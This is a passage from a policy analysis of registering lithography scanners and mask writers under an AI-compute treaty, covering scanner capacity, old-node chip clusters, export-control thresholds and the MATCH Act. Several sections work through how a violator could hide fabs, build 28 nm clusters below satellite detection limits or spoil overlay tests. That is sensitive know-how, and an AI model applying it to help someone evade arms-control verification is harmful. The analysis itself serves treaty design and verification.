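because the class that runs out of capacity first holds up all the others. The 3 nm production line described earlier has five EUV scanners, two immersion, one dry ArF, two KrF and one i-line. On the same assumptions about speed and rework, its EUV scanners can support 12,000 wafers a month, immersion 11,700, dry ArF 20,300, KrF 15,200 and i-line 41,300. The line therefore makes 11,700 wafers a month, and its dry machines stand idle for part of the time.

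The table shows what happens when the line gains or loses machines. When it loses some, the fab moves the layers those machines printed to scanners with finer resolution where it can.

| Change to the line | Wafers a month | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11,700 | – |
| Five hidden KrF scanners added | 11,700 | none |
| One hidden EUV and one hidden immersion scanner added | 14,400 | +23% |
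| One EUV scanner removed | 9,600 | −18% |
| One KrF scanner removed | 11,100 | −5% |
| All four dry scanners removed | 7,600 | −35% |
| All four dry scanners removed, two immersion scanners added | 11,700 | none |

An owner gains nothing by hiding KrF scanners without also hiding EUV or immersion scanners. A fab that lost all its dry machines could recover by buying two more immersion scanners for about €156 million. Four new dry machines would have cost about €59 million, so the switch adds roughly 7% to the price of the line's scanners. A real fab would also need somewhat more time, because some of the layers moved to immersion use thick resist.

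Worldwide, the dry fleet has even more slack. At typical speed, all the EUV scanners in operation could print enough wafers for 93 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems a year. Suppose only ASML's dry machines were available, half of them could not take 300 mm wafers, and the rest ran at half the speed of new ones. The KrF machines could still support about 180 gigawatts a year and the dry ArF machines about 115. All these figures leave out the other chips that the dry machines and EUV scanners have to print.

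Market evidence also suggests that a lack of KrF scanners isn't limiting AI chip supply. Epoch AI lists the main chokepoints as TSMC, high-bandwidth memory and ASML's EUV machines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that AI companies blame chip manufacturing capacity for holding back their expansion, and quotes a Broadcom executive who says TSMC is reaching its limits. If a lack of KrF scanners were part of the problem, chipmakers would be buying more of them, but ASML's KrF sales halved in 2025. Chipmakers use KrF mainly to save money, and Nikon markets its KrF scanner as a way to offset the cost of multi-patterning elsewhere on the chip.

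By the same calculation, a secret fab printing Huawei's 1.6 million dies a year without any dry machines would have to move 37 more exposures per wafer to immersion. Those layers can be printed at normal speed with little rework, so they would add only 1.8 scanners to the 6.2 the fab already needed. A perfect registry of all 7,000 to 11,000 dry machines would therefore force the violator to hide eight immersion scanners instead of seven.

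### What a fab could make with older machines alone

A violator with no access to EUV or immersion scanners could make only chips with coarser features. A dry ArF scanner can print lines about 114 nm apart in one exposure. Two interleaved exposures can reduce that to 57 nm, if the second set of lines is aligned accurately enough with the first.

One can put a rough number on "accurately enough". The finest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm, so the gaps are 20 nm wide, and the 2.5 nm error that Lithos Graphien considers too large at that node is an eighth of a gap. If an eighth is the most a fab can tolerate, the finest pitch it can reach by interleaving is

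p = 16 × overlay

and a fab using two exposures is held back either by this limit or by half the single-exposure pitch, whichever is coarser. The figures for the best machines come from Nikon, which gives single-machine overlay of 2 nm or less for its dry ArF scanner and down to 2.5 nm for its KrF scanner.

| Machine | Overlay (nm) | Pitch, one exposure (nm) | Pitch, two exposures (nm) | What stops it |
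|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF, matched machines | 4–5 | 114 | 64–80 | Overlay |
| Dry ArF, best single machine | 2 | 114 | 57 | Resolution |
| KrF, matched machines | 5–7.5 | 160 | 80–120 | Overlay |
| KrF, best single machine | 2.5 | 160 | 80 | Resolution |
| i-line | 20 | 440 | 320 | Overlay |

The finest wires in TSMC's 28 nm process repeat roughly every 90 nm, so a fab with ordinary dry ArF scanners could make chips of about that generation by printing the finest layers twice. The 16 nm generation, whose finest wires repeat every 64 nm, would need overlay of 4 nm, which only the better dry machines reach. Sidewall films would help with the lines but not with the cuts and vias. Scanners from the 1990s have much worse overlay than the machines in the table, so a fab that relied on them would do better to aim for 65 nm or 130 nm chips.

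### Matching 16 H100s with old chips

Whether such chips would matter depends on how much computing power a violator needs. Scher and colleagues' draft sets one of the lowest proposed limits, prohibiting anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. They chose 16 partly because a cluster that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft prohibits a training run. It would also have cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one by accident.

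The best evidence on what a 28 nm AI chip can do comes from Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered the company's data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak of 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, from a chip of at most 331 mm² rated at 75 watts. On 16-bit numbers the chip ran at a quarter of that speed, 23 trillion. Sixteen H100s perform 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second, as many as 688 TPUs. Under the draft treaty's measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, they equal 344 TPUs, because the TPU is rated in its faster 8-bit mode.

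These figures overstate how well old chips would train AI, because Google built the TPU only to run finished AI systems. Training usually needs floating-point arithmetic, which takes more circuitry and energy, and it needs faster memory. Slow memory limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested, even though none involved training. Nvidia's K80, another 28 nm product, could handle training, and researchers often used it in 2015. In Google's servers each K80 die performed 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second at 150 watts, so matching the 16 H100s would take 5,650 dies. A 28 nm chip designed for training would fall somewhere between the TPU and the K80. The table assumes that matching the H100s would take three times as many of these chips as TPUs.

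For 65 nm and 130 nm, the table keeps the TPU's size and clock speed. Transistor count is assumed to fall with the square of the nominal node size, and energy per operation to rise with the node size and the square of the supply voltage (0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 volts). Each wafer yields 130 good chips. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* puts a 7 nm wafer at $9,346. Wafers at older nodes are much cheaper, and the table uses $3,000, $2,000 and $1,500. Packaging, memory and a share of a server add an assumed $500 per chip, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

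| Hardware matching 16 H100s | Chips | Wafers | Chip power (kW) | Hardware cost | Electricity for five years, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | under 1 | 11 | $0.5 million | $0.07 million |
| 28 nm | 2,100 | 16 | 155 | $1.1 million | $1.0 million |
| 65 nm | 11,000 | 86 | 540 | $5.7 million | $3.4 million |
| 130 nm | 45,000 | 340 | 1,300 | $23 million | $8 million |

Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of two or three, and the costs exclude chip design, probably tens of millions of dollars at 28 nm. The 45,000 small chips would also spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. In total, the 28 nm cluster costs about four times as much as the H100s, the 65 nm cluster 16 times and the 130 nm cluster more than 50 times. In 2020, *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly put the overall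 costs and delays of using older AI chips at no less than ten times those of the newest ones, mostly because of energy.

CSET concluded that nobody could develop leading AI systems on such hardware. That is right for a company competing at the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a treaty with a limit of 16 H100s. A government could easily pay $2 million, or even $30 million. It would not have to wait long for a design either, since Google had its TPU running in data centres 15 months after starting the project. The chip was fairly simple, with control circuits taking up 2% of its area.

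Old scanners could also produce these chips in quantity. Sixteen wafers are less than one standard batch of 25 and, at 60 exposures a wafer, would take one scanner about five hours. A dry-only 28 nm line running all year could make roughly 23,000 H100-equivalents per scanner. That is about half of the 43,000 that each immersion scanner supports in the Huawei example, where poor yields waste most of the more advanced wafers.

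The electricity demand would stop a violator. Those 23,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 320 megawatts with cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts. The violator would have to hide a data centre that uses about as much electricity as Colossus to get about a ninth of its computing power.

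Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, unless somebody deliberately conceals them. A site reaches that size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents with modern chips, but at about 700 with 28 nm chips, 200 with 65 nm chips and 90 with 130 nm chips. Satellites would therefore probably miss a 28 nm cluster worth 100 H100s. A machine registry would not reveal it either, because an ordinary chip factory could print the necessary wafers in a day or two with the machines it already has.

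Drafters could do more about old chips by fixing a definition. Scher and colleagues treat AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, so their 28 nm cut-off, taken literally, would exclude AI processors made at 65 nm, no matter how many were connected. Their commentary points to a better rule of judging a cluster by its total computing capacity, regardless of how its chips were made. The draft also has a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Google's TPU had 8 gibibytes of memory, so about 150 of them would reach that limit, long before they matched the H100s in speed.

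### New dry scanners on an immersion platform

So far "older" has meant both an older type of light source and an older machine. But a tool with an older type of light source is no longer necessarily an old machine, because ASML and Nikon still develop new dry scanners with technology from their best immersion models.

ASML originally developed its NXT platform for immersion scanners. Its first dry scanner on that platform prints more than 300 wafers an hour, with overlay better than 4.5 nm on real products (ASML, *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*). A KrF scanner on the same platform reaches 400 wafers an hour (ASML, *TWINSCAN NXT:870B*), compared with 260 for the older design (ASML, *TWINSCAN XT:860N*). Nikon describes the overlay of its dry scanners as comparable to that of immersion scanners.

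Many immersion scanners still in use are slower than Nikon's dry ArF scanner. According to Raaijmakers in the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*, ASML's 2010 immersion model, the NXT:1950i, printed 175 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 3 nm. Nikon's scanner is faster and has a smaller overlay error, though the comparison is loose because the makers don't all measure overlay in the same way. Later immersion models outperformed Nikon's scanner. *EUV Lithography System* (2015), a trade notice about ASML's NXT:1980Di, lists a matched-machine overlay of 2 nm and 275 wafers an hour for that model.

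The speed of these tools matters little. A KrF scanner that prints 400 wafers an hour lets a fab use fewer KrF machines, but it does not raise the output of a line limited by its EUV or immersion scanners.

Good overlay is more serious, because it could let a fab without immersion scanners make 16 nm chips. At a pitch of 64 nm, a 2 nm error takes up only a sixteenth of the gap between lines. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, used a refined version of TSMC's 16 nm process and performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. About 127 V100s match 16 H100s, and at 300 watts each they draw 38 kilowatts, a quarter of what the 28 nm cluster would need. A site using V100s could reach about 3,000 H100-equivalents before it drew 10 megawatts.

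Even the best dry scanner is a poor substitute for an immersion scanner at 7 nm. To print wires 40 nm apart, a fab needs three dry ArF exposures instead of the two needed with immersion. Holes are harder because they are close together in both directions, so the number of exposures grows with the square of the ratio between the finest pitch the scanner can print in one exposure and the pitch required. The finest pitch for a dry scanner is 114 nm, so a dense grid of holes at a 40 nm pitch would take (114/40)², or about eight exposures, compared with about four on an immersion scanner. Each exposure adds overlay error and another chance of ruining the wafer. No fab is known to have made 7 nm chips this way.

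Dry ArF scanners could also supply spare parts for immersion ArF scanners. Both use light of the same wavelength, and scanners built on one platform probably share some stages, sensors and electronics. An owner cut off from ASML's service might buy a new dry ArF scanner and strip it to keep a hidden immersion scanner running, but would still need another source for the water system and the immersion lens.

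The case for registering new dry ArF scanners is therefore stronger than for the rest of the dry fleet, and listing them would be fairly easy. ASML sold only 76 dry ArF machines of all models from 2023 to 2025, and both makers have recent delivery records. The case for new KrF scanners is weaker. Two exposures on the best of them reach a pitch of 80 nm, which is enough for 28 nm chips but not for 16 nm. Listing them would also take more work, since ASML sold 414 KrF machines in the same three years.

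### The case for listing them all

Supporters of a complete list can argue that exempting dry machines would let an owner hide an immersion scanner, either by declaring it as a dry one or by keeping it in an old factory that inspectors never visit because nothing there is on the list. An engineer who looked at the machine would spot the false declaration, because a dry scanner has no water supply at the lens. Hiding a scanner in an old factory is a real danger, but the treaty could address it without registering every machine there. It could let inspectors enter any chip factory they suspect, as the challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft would allow.

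A complete list would also be very hard to compile. If inspectors found 98% of 9,000 dry machines, 180 would still be missing, most of them for innocent reasons.

Purchases of dry machines might also reveal a secret fab, because its owner needs them to print the ordinary layers. However, a secret fab making 80,000 wafers a year at 7 nm, with 37 dry exposures per wafer, would need only about two modern dry scanners. If inspectors lost track of 5% of the 350 to 550 dry machines resold each year, they would have about 20 unexplained sales, and two more would be hard to notice.

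Reports from the makers would provide the same clue more cheaply. Requiring ASML, Canon and Nikon to report their dry scanner sales, which total fewer than 400 a year, would cover nearly all new dry scanners made outside China without any inspections. It would miss second-hand machines, which a careful violator would prefer.

The best argument for a complete list is that older tools may matter more in the future. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chipmaking equipment becomes more valuable as better algorithms force a treaty to lower its limits on computing power. If a few hundred H100-equivalents became dangerous, 28 nm chips made with dry scanners would be a practical way to get that much computing power.

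For now, a violator who wanted a few hundred H100-equivalents would find it easier to get existing chips than to set up a 28 nm production line. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. A lower limit also makes a machine registry less useful, because a few hundred wafers would be hard to notice in the normal output of almost any fab.

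This reply will get weaker as the untraced chips wear out. If the treaty lasted for decades, new production on old machines could become the main route to hidden computing power, and a registry started then would have no records of where those machines had been. Collecting reports of new sales from the first year would cost very little and would give a later registry some records to start from.

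## Setting the line by resolution or by overlay

A registry that lists EUV and immersion scanners but leaves out most older machines needs a written rule for telling the two groups apart. Export-control officials have tried several such rules on the same machines, and treaty drafters can learn from how well each one worked.

An export official classifies a machine once, on paper, before the maker ships it. An inspector would examine that machine years later, after upgrades and perhaps a change of owner, and the owner might want it off the registry. So inspectors have to be able to check the registry's threshold on site, and an upgrade should not move a machine across it. The threshold also has to sort machines by how much they matter to AI chips.

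### The lines governments have drawn

The simplest way to draw the line is by wavelength. US rules control any scanner that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV scanners. The rule does not depend on how the machine makes its light, so it would also cover the accelerator-based design at Tsinghua University.

For scanners at 193 nm and above, governments have used resolution and single-machine overlay.

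| Rule | Resolution | Single-machine overlay | Immersion scanners it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as of October 2022 | 45 nm or less, with k1 = 0.35 | No limit | None |
| Netherlands, June 2023 | 45 nm or less, with k1 = 0.25 | 1.50 nm or less | Models newer than ASML's NXT:1980Di |
| United States, October 2023 | 45 nm or less, with k1 = 0.25 | 2.4 nm or less, in two bands split at 1.50 nm | Models newer than ASML's 1965Ci |
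| United States, December 2024 | Unchanged | Same two bands, with lighter controls on the second | Unchanged |

The first two rows and the model names come from Lithos Graphien, who attributes the k1 of 0.35 to the Commerce Department's October 2022 rules. The scanner line was probably older, because the equipment entry the department created that month covered machines for depositing metal, judging by the later rule that replaced it.

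That later rule is *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. It lowered k1 to 0.25 and added the two overlay bands. The second band, from 1.50 to 2.4 nm, went beyond the Dutch limit, so the United States also had to control machines that the Dutch government was willing to allow to be exported. US law normally applies to a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up a minimum share of its value. The rule cut that minimum to zero for scanners in the second band intended for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country controlled the same machines.

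The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then set different controls for the two overlay bands. Scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less still need a licence for any buyer in China. Those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm moved to a new category for equipment that helps make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older ones. Controls on that category depend on the buyer and the machine's intended use.

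In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres write that the three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023 to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. The governments have never published its details. Japan then also extended its controls to a broader range of equipment related to immersion lithography.

### How k1 decides the result

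The figure of 45 nm stayed the same from 2022 to 2024. The change in k1 made the difference, because a scanner counts as 45 nm or finer when

λ / NA ≤ 45 / k1

The limit on the right is 129 nm with k1 = 0.35 and 180 nm with k1 = 0.25. The best immersion scanners, at 143 nm, fall between the two.

| Tool class | λ / NA (nm) | Counted resolution at k1 = 0.35 (nm) | Counted resolution at k1 = 0.25 (nm) |
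|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, standard | 41 | 14 | 10 |
| Immersion ArF | 143 | 50, escapes | 36, caught |
| Dry ArF | 208 | 73, escapes | 52, escapes |
| KrF | 267 | 93, escapes | 67, escapes |
| i-line | 562 | 197, escapes | 140, escapes |

Any k1 above 0.315 would exempt every immersion scanner from a 45 nm line. The line would cover the best dry ArF scanner only if k1 were below 0.217, which is less than the physical minimum for a single exposure. Every value from 0.25 to 0.31 therefore gives the same list. At k1 = 0.25, no class is close to the line, with an immersion scanner 9 nm below it and the best dry ArF scanner 7 nm above it.

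Lithos Graphien objects that the rules use the formula backwards. An engineer starts with the pattern to be printed and works out k1 from that, whereas the rules fix k1 and work out a resolution that no real scanner achieves. The lowest usable k1 on an immersion scanner is about 0.27, which gives 38 nm. This is true but does little harm in a registry, which needs the 36 nm figure only to put machines in the right order, not to predict what a fab will print. That order depends on the wavelength and the aperture, which both come from the machine's design.

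Advertised resolutions would be a worse basis, because makers assume different values of k1. ASML's figure of 38 nm for immersion corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, and its figure of 220 nm for an i-line machine corresponds to 0.39. A maker could also move a scanner across the line by advertising a coarser resolution.

Lithos Graphien suggests replacing the formula with a limit on the lens's numerical aperture. For 193 nm light the two rules are equivalent, since 45 nm at k1 = 0.25 corresponds to an aperture of 1.07, which no dry scanner can reach. The 2024 US rule already uses an aperture threshold in one entry, which covers certain measuring machines designed to improve immersion scanners with an aperture above 1.3.

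A maker could get around either version with software that restricts how much of the lens a scanner uses. It could cap an immersion scanner at an aperture of 1.05, for example, and declare it as 46 nm. The cap would be a handicap while it lasted. Lithos Graphien estimates that holding the Chinese flash memory maker YMTC below 1.1 would leave its memory capacity about 20% behind its competitors', and YMTC would have to remake its photomasks. But a later software change could remove the cap. A treaty can address this in one sentence by counting the largest aperture the lens was built for, whatever the current settings.

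### Why overlay is harder to use

The US rules cover a scanner only if it has both a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay under the limit. Lithos Graphien read the resolution line as a separate test and warned that enforcing it would ban every immersion scanner, including models that went out of production more than a decade ago. The wording of the Bureau of Industry and Security rule does not support that reading. Because both conditions must be met, the overlay limit can only shorten the list, by excluding the immersion scanners with the poorest overlay.

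Setting the line by overlay alone would sort machines even less well. An overlay limit of 2.4 nm would cover Nikon's dry ArF scanner, whose single-machine overlay is 2 nm or less, but might miss ASML's 2010 immersion scanner, at 3 nm. The immersion scanner is far more useful for making AI chips.

The rules also use the overlay value for a single machine ("dedicated chuck overlay"), but most fabs run matched sets of scanners, which have nearly twice the error. A scanner rated at 2.4 nm by itself might show 4.5 nm in daily production, so its owner could give inspectors genuine production records that make it appear well outside the limit. An old catch-all entry in the US rules uses a matched-machine figure, but at 0.3 micrometres it is too coarse to sort modern scanners.

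Even the single-machine value is open to dispute. ASML's scanners have two chucks, the tables that take turns holding wafers. The term "dedicated chuck overlay" suggests that both patterns are printed on the same chuck, but the definition requires only the same machine. An owner and an inspector could therefore run different tests and both claim to have followed the rule.

Measuring overlay on site would be difficult. The inspector would have to print two patterns on a test wafer and compare them on a separate measuring machine. The 2024 rule controls measuring machines accurate to 0.5 nm or better, but an inspector using one that only just met that threshold could not reliably tell a scanner at 1.4 nm from one at 1.6 nm. The owner would also have to help run the test, and would benefit from a bad result. It is much easier to make a good scanner perform badly for a day than to make a dry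 scanner look like an immersion scanner.

A scanner's overlay value can also change after delivery. In 2023 Lithos Graphien expected ASML to respond to the new US limit by shipping the same NXT:1980Di hardware with software that limited its overlay accuracy. ASML could restore that accuracy if the rules were relaxed or the scanner was resold. Two physically identical machines would then fall on different sides of the line because their software was set differently.

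American officials have had to add controls to protect the line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule covers equipment that raises a controlled scanner's hourly output by more than 1%, software and technology for the same purpose, and measuring machines that improve overlay. Another part of the rule deals with software keys that customers need to run or renew a product. Keys that switch on dormant features in a working product stay under older policies that vary by type of product, even though, according to the rule, such a key can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one. A registry with an overlay limit would need similar additions and a way to inspect software.

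Fabs can work around a scanner's rating by running the scanner more slowly, measuring more and reprinting, and self-aligned patterning makes the rating even less important. Fabs also use many of the machines needed for self-aligned patterning to make chips at much older nodes, so Lithos Graphien predicts that controls on those machines would be very hard to enforce.

As a rule of thumb, the finest pitch is 16 times the overlay, so an overlay of 2.4 nm allows a pitch of about 38 nm, close to the 40 nm of TSMC's 7 nm process. The 1.50 nm limit covered only scanners more precise than 7 nm production requires, so it exempted others that were good enough. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that most of the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese firms bought in 2024 came from the NXT:1980 series. Seven of these would be enough to make a year's supply of Huawei's AI dies.

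The 2.4 nm limit is better but still exempts too many scanners. By the same rule of thumb, a scanner with 3 nm overlay can reach a pitch of 48 nm, which is fine enough for 16 nm chips. Lithos Graphien likewise wrote that the 2023 rules would probably block 7 nm and 10 nm chips but not 14 nm ones.

Overlay would also be difficult to verify for immersion scanners made in China, because inspectors would have to rely on a state-owned manufacturer's figures or run the test themselves. By contrast, they could see without the manufacturer's help that the machines use water.

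### All immersion scanners, or only the capable ones

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would remove the overlay limit and ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. A bipartisan group of 15 members of Congress introduced it in April 2026. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

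The act was not law as of 5 December 2026. That day, 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reported that Congress was trying to add it to the annual defence bill, with a final vote expected before the year-end recess. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill is a good way to get the act passed, but this year's has been unusually contentious. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's.

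Support for chip controls has grown since then. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip-export bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he cleared three of them for the defence package. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so it covers finished chips rather than lithography tools.

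The Dutch government objects to the act's reach beyond US borders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling such measures "unacceptable between partners". 葉 writes that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly told reporters that allies should settle export controls through discussion. Both complaints are about who decides, not about whether immersion scanners are the right machines to control. A registry the Netherlands had negotiated and signed would not raise the same objection.

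ASML has more to lose, since JPMorgan estimates that the act would cut its expected 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. According to the 2024 US rule, its controls were calibrated to hamper advanced chip production without much effect on global supply chains, and calibrated controls tend to be more complex. The overlay bands are part of that compromise. A registry would not block any sales, and listing one more scanner would mean some paperwork and an occasional visit for its owner, so drafters have less reason than export officials to exempt machines.

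@lithos_graphein makes the most detailed case against cutting off service. Immersion scanners produce data about their own operation that even the fabs running them cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. A local toolmaker that took over maintenance would get this data along with the hardware, so @lithos_graphein expects a servicing ban to help China copy the machines.

The same author argues that continued sales of some ASML scanners would keep Chinese competitors out of the market forever. "Forever" is too strong, since the state-owned toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna already plans to test its machines in Chinese fabs. The point about data is more persuasive, although nobody outside ASML can say how much the data would reveal. It also matters for a registry, because a servicing ban could leave a company owned by the inspected state in control of one of the few independent checks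 on an owner's declarations.

Fedasiuk and Torres still want to restrict servicing, because otherwise China could keep its present fleet running indefinitely. They would restrict it for machines above a technical threshold, whoever operates them. This is part of a wider proposal for capability-based controls to complement the MATCH Act. Regulators would set limits on aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion capability, though the proposal doesn't give numbers for them. They would presumptively deny applications to export machines above those limits to China, but would not control immersion scanners that are no use for advanced chips.

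The US rules have included capability limits since at least 2023, through the resolution line and the overlay bands, so Fedasiuk and Torres are only partly right to describe the present system as focused on what chips a buyer claims to make. But in the second band those limits apply only to certain buyers and uses, and a scanner sold for ordinary chips can later make advanced ones. Applying the limits to a whole country would close that gap. A registry would close it automatically because it lists machines regardless of their declared purpose.

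One good proposal for a registry is to judge a machine by what it could do after refurbishment. This would account for software that limits a machine's performance and for later upgrades. It would also bring most immersion scanners onto the list, because owners have many ways to improve a mediocre scanner's results. Probably only the oldest immersion machines would be exempt. Inspectors would then have to study every model's upgrade path to exempt a fairly small number of scanners.

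### Which line an inspector could use

The table applies the three tests to each line. "Resolution" means 45 nm or less, calculated from the aperture the lens was built for.

| Line | Can an inspector check it on site? | Does it hold after an upgrade? | Does it sort by relevance to AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength shorter than 193 nm | Yes, from the light source | Yes | Partly; it misses all immersion scanners |
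| Resolution, k1 = 0.35 | Yes, from the light source and lens model | Yes | No better than the wavelength line |
| Resolution, k1 = 0.25 | Yes, in the same way | Yes | Fairly well; it catches all the best immersion scanners and no dry ones |
| The same, with overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Only with a test the owner can spoil | No | Poorly; it misses scanners that can make 7 nm chips |
| The same, with overlay of 2.4 nm or less | Only with a test the owner can spoil | No | Better, but it misses scanners that can make 16 nm chips |
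| All immersion scanners | Yes, from the water supply at the lens | Yes | About as well as resolution at k1 = 0.25 |
| Capability after refurbishment | Only with detailed knowledge of each model | Yes, if the assessment anticipates the upgrade | Potentially best, depending on the numbers |

The resolution line at k1 = 0.25 and the line around all immersion scanners produce nearly the same list. The immersion line is easier to apply, since an inspector can see the water system but needs documents to establish the aperture. The resolution line would be a useful backup because it would catch a future 193 nm scanner that reached a high aperture with a liquid other than water. A treaty could list any scanner that met either description, along with every tool that uses a wavelength below 193 nm.

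Nanoimprint machines would need their own entry. The US rules cover those that can make features of 45 nm or less, which would include Canon's. The rules also set two overlay bands for nanoimprint, one up to 1.5 nm and the other from 1.5 to 4.0 nm, but a registry could omit these for the same reasons as for scanners.

None of these lines can separate scanners that print AI chips from scanners that print memory for phones, because the same machine can do either. Adding an overlay limit would shorten the list mostly by exempting older immersion scanners, including ones a violator could use, but many of the newer ones in memory fabs would still be listed.

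Drafters might also want to list new dry ArF scanners, whose overlay is good enough for 16 nm chips, without listing every dry scanner. Moving the resolution line from 45 to 60 nm at k1 = 0.25 would add dry ArF scanners with a numerical aperture above about 0.80 and still exclude KrF scanners, which resolve no finer than 67 nm. An overlay limit could then separate new scanners from old ones, but the year of manufacture would be more reliable because upgrades can't change it.

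## Mask writers and mask shops as an alternative or a complement

Each mask holds one layer of a particular chip's design, so a list of masks could separate AI processors from phone memory, which a list of scanners cannot do. Al Ramiah and colleagues' suggested register already includes EUV photomasks among the consumables in its second tier. Treaty drafters could also list the machines that draw the masks, either instead of scanners or alongside them.

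### How a mask shop makes a set

A mask shop starts with the chip designer's data, which describes every shape on every layer. Software distorts the shapes slightly to compensate for blurring by the scanner's optics. The corrected files can be very large, and Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, mentions files of 5 terabytes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*.

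The shop then takes a blank, a plate of quartz or glass coated with a light-blocking film and resist. A machine called a mask writer draws the pattern in the resist, four times as large as it will be on the wafer. The shop develops and etches the plate, compares it with the customer's data and repairs any defects. It then cleans the plate and usually fits a pellicle, a thin transparent film that keeps dust off the pattern. Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of an American company that makes masks for other firms, says much of its work ships within one day to three weeks. Some chip masks take two to three months.

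Laser writers draw the coarser patterns and, according to Semiconductor Digest, typically produce most of the masks made each year. Finer patterns need electron beams. Older electron-beam writers shape a single beam into small blocks and expose them one at a time, so complicated patterns take longer. A multi-beam writer uses hundreds of thousands of beams and switches each one on or off as the mask moves underneath, so its speed hardly depends on the pattern.

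*Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (2026) describes a machine with 590,000 beams that writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as a shaped-beam writer. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, who wrote the paper, all work for the machine's Austrian maker, IMS Nanofabrication. Tekscend Photomask (2024), a Japanese mask maker, reports that another IMS model cut the writing time for complex masks from several days to between 7 and 12 hours. Lithographer Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that the slowest part of making a mask is now finding defects, repairing them and checking the repairs.

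EUV masks are harder to make than DUV masks and wear out sooner. They reflect light instead of letting it through, and the mask shop has to map the flaws in each blank first so it can place the pattern around them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says the company uses EUV masks without pellicles because pellicles slow the scanner too much. Micron therefore has to clean its masks more often, and it keeps duplicates so the scanners can keep running.

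A 3 nm AI processor needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Levinson cites an estimate of $10 million to $20 million for a complex logic chip's mask set. If each EUV mask costs six times as much as each of the others, the 20 EUV masks make up about 70% of the set's price. In a $15 million set, each EUV mask would cost roughly half a million dollars. Chips made without EUV need more masks. TSMC's 7 nm chips took about 87, and in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Fujimura recalls sets of over 100.

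### Who makes the writers and who owns them

Only IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare sell multi-beam mask writers, so the market is nearly as concentrated as the one for EUV scanners. In TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth*, Fujimura says multi-beam machines write practically all production EUV masks. IMS developed its machine in a consortium with Intel, TSMC, Photronics and the Japanese mask maker DNP. It has supplied production models since 2016, and its first commercial machine used a platform from Japan's JEOL. More companies make shaped-beam and laser writers, including JEOL and Vistec for electron beams and Sweden's Mycronic for lasers.

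Nobody publishes how many mask writers are in use. Global Info Research's *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market 2026* (2026) values the 2025 market at $1.8 billion, enough to buy 36 multi-beam writers at an assumed $50 million each. Ten years of such sales would make 360 machines, but sales were presumably lower at first, and some of the money went to other equipment. A reasonable guess is about 100 multi-beam writers, though the true number could be half or twice that.

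The estimate for shaped-beam writers has a better basis, though an old one. Eleven mask makers reported producing about 600,000 masks in the year to June 2019. They wrote 30% of them with shaped beams, at an average of 8.64 hours each. That is 1.55 million hours of writing, which would take about 210 machines writing 85% of the time. The total for all electron-beam writers is then around 300, close to the number of EUV scanners. The total has probably risen since. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), a trade forum, 88% of industry experts expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years.

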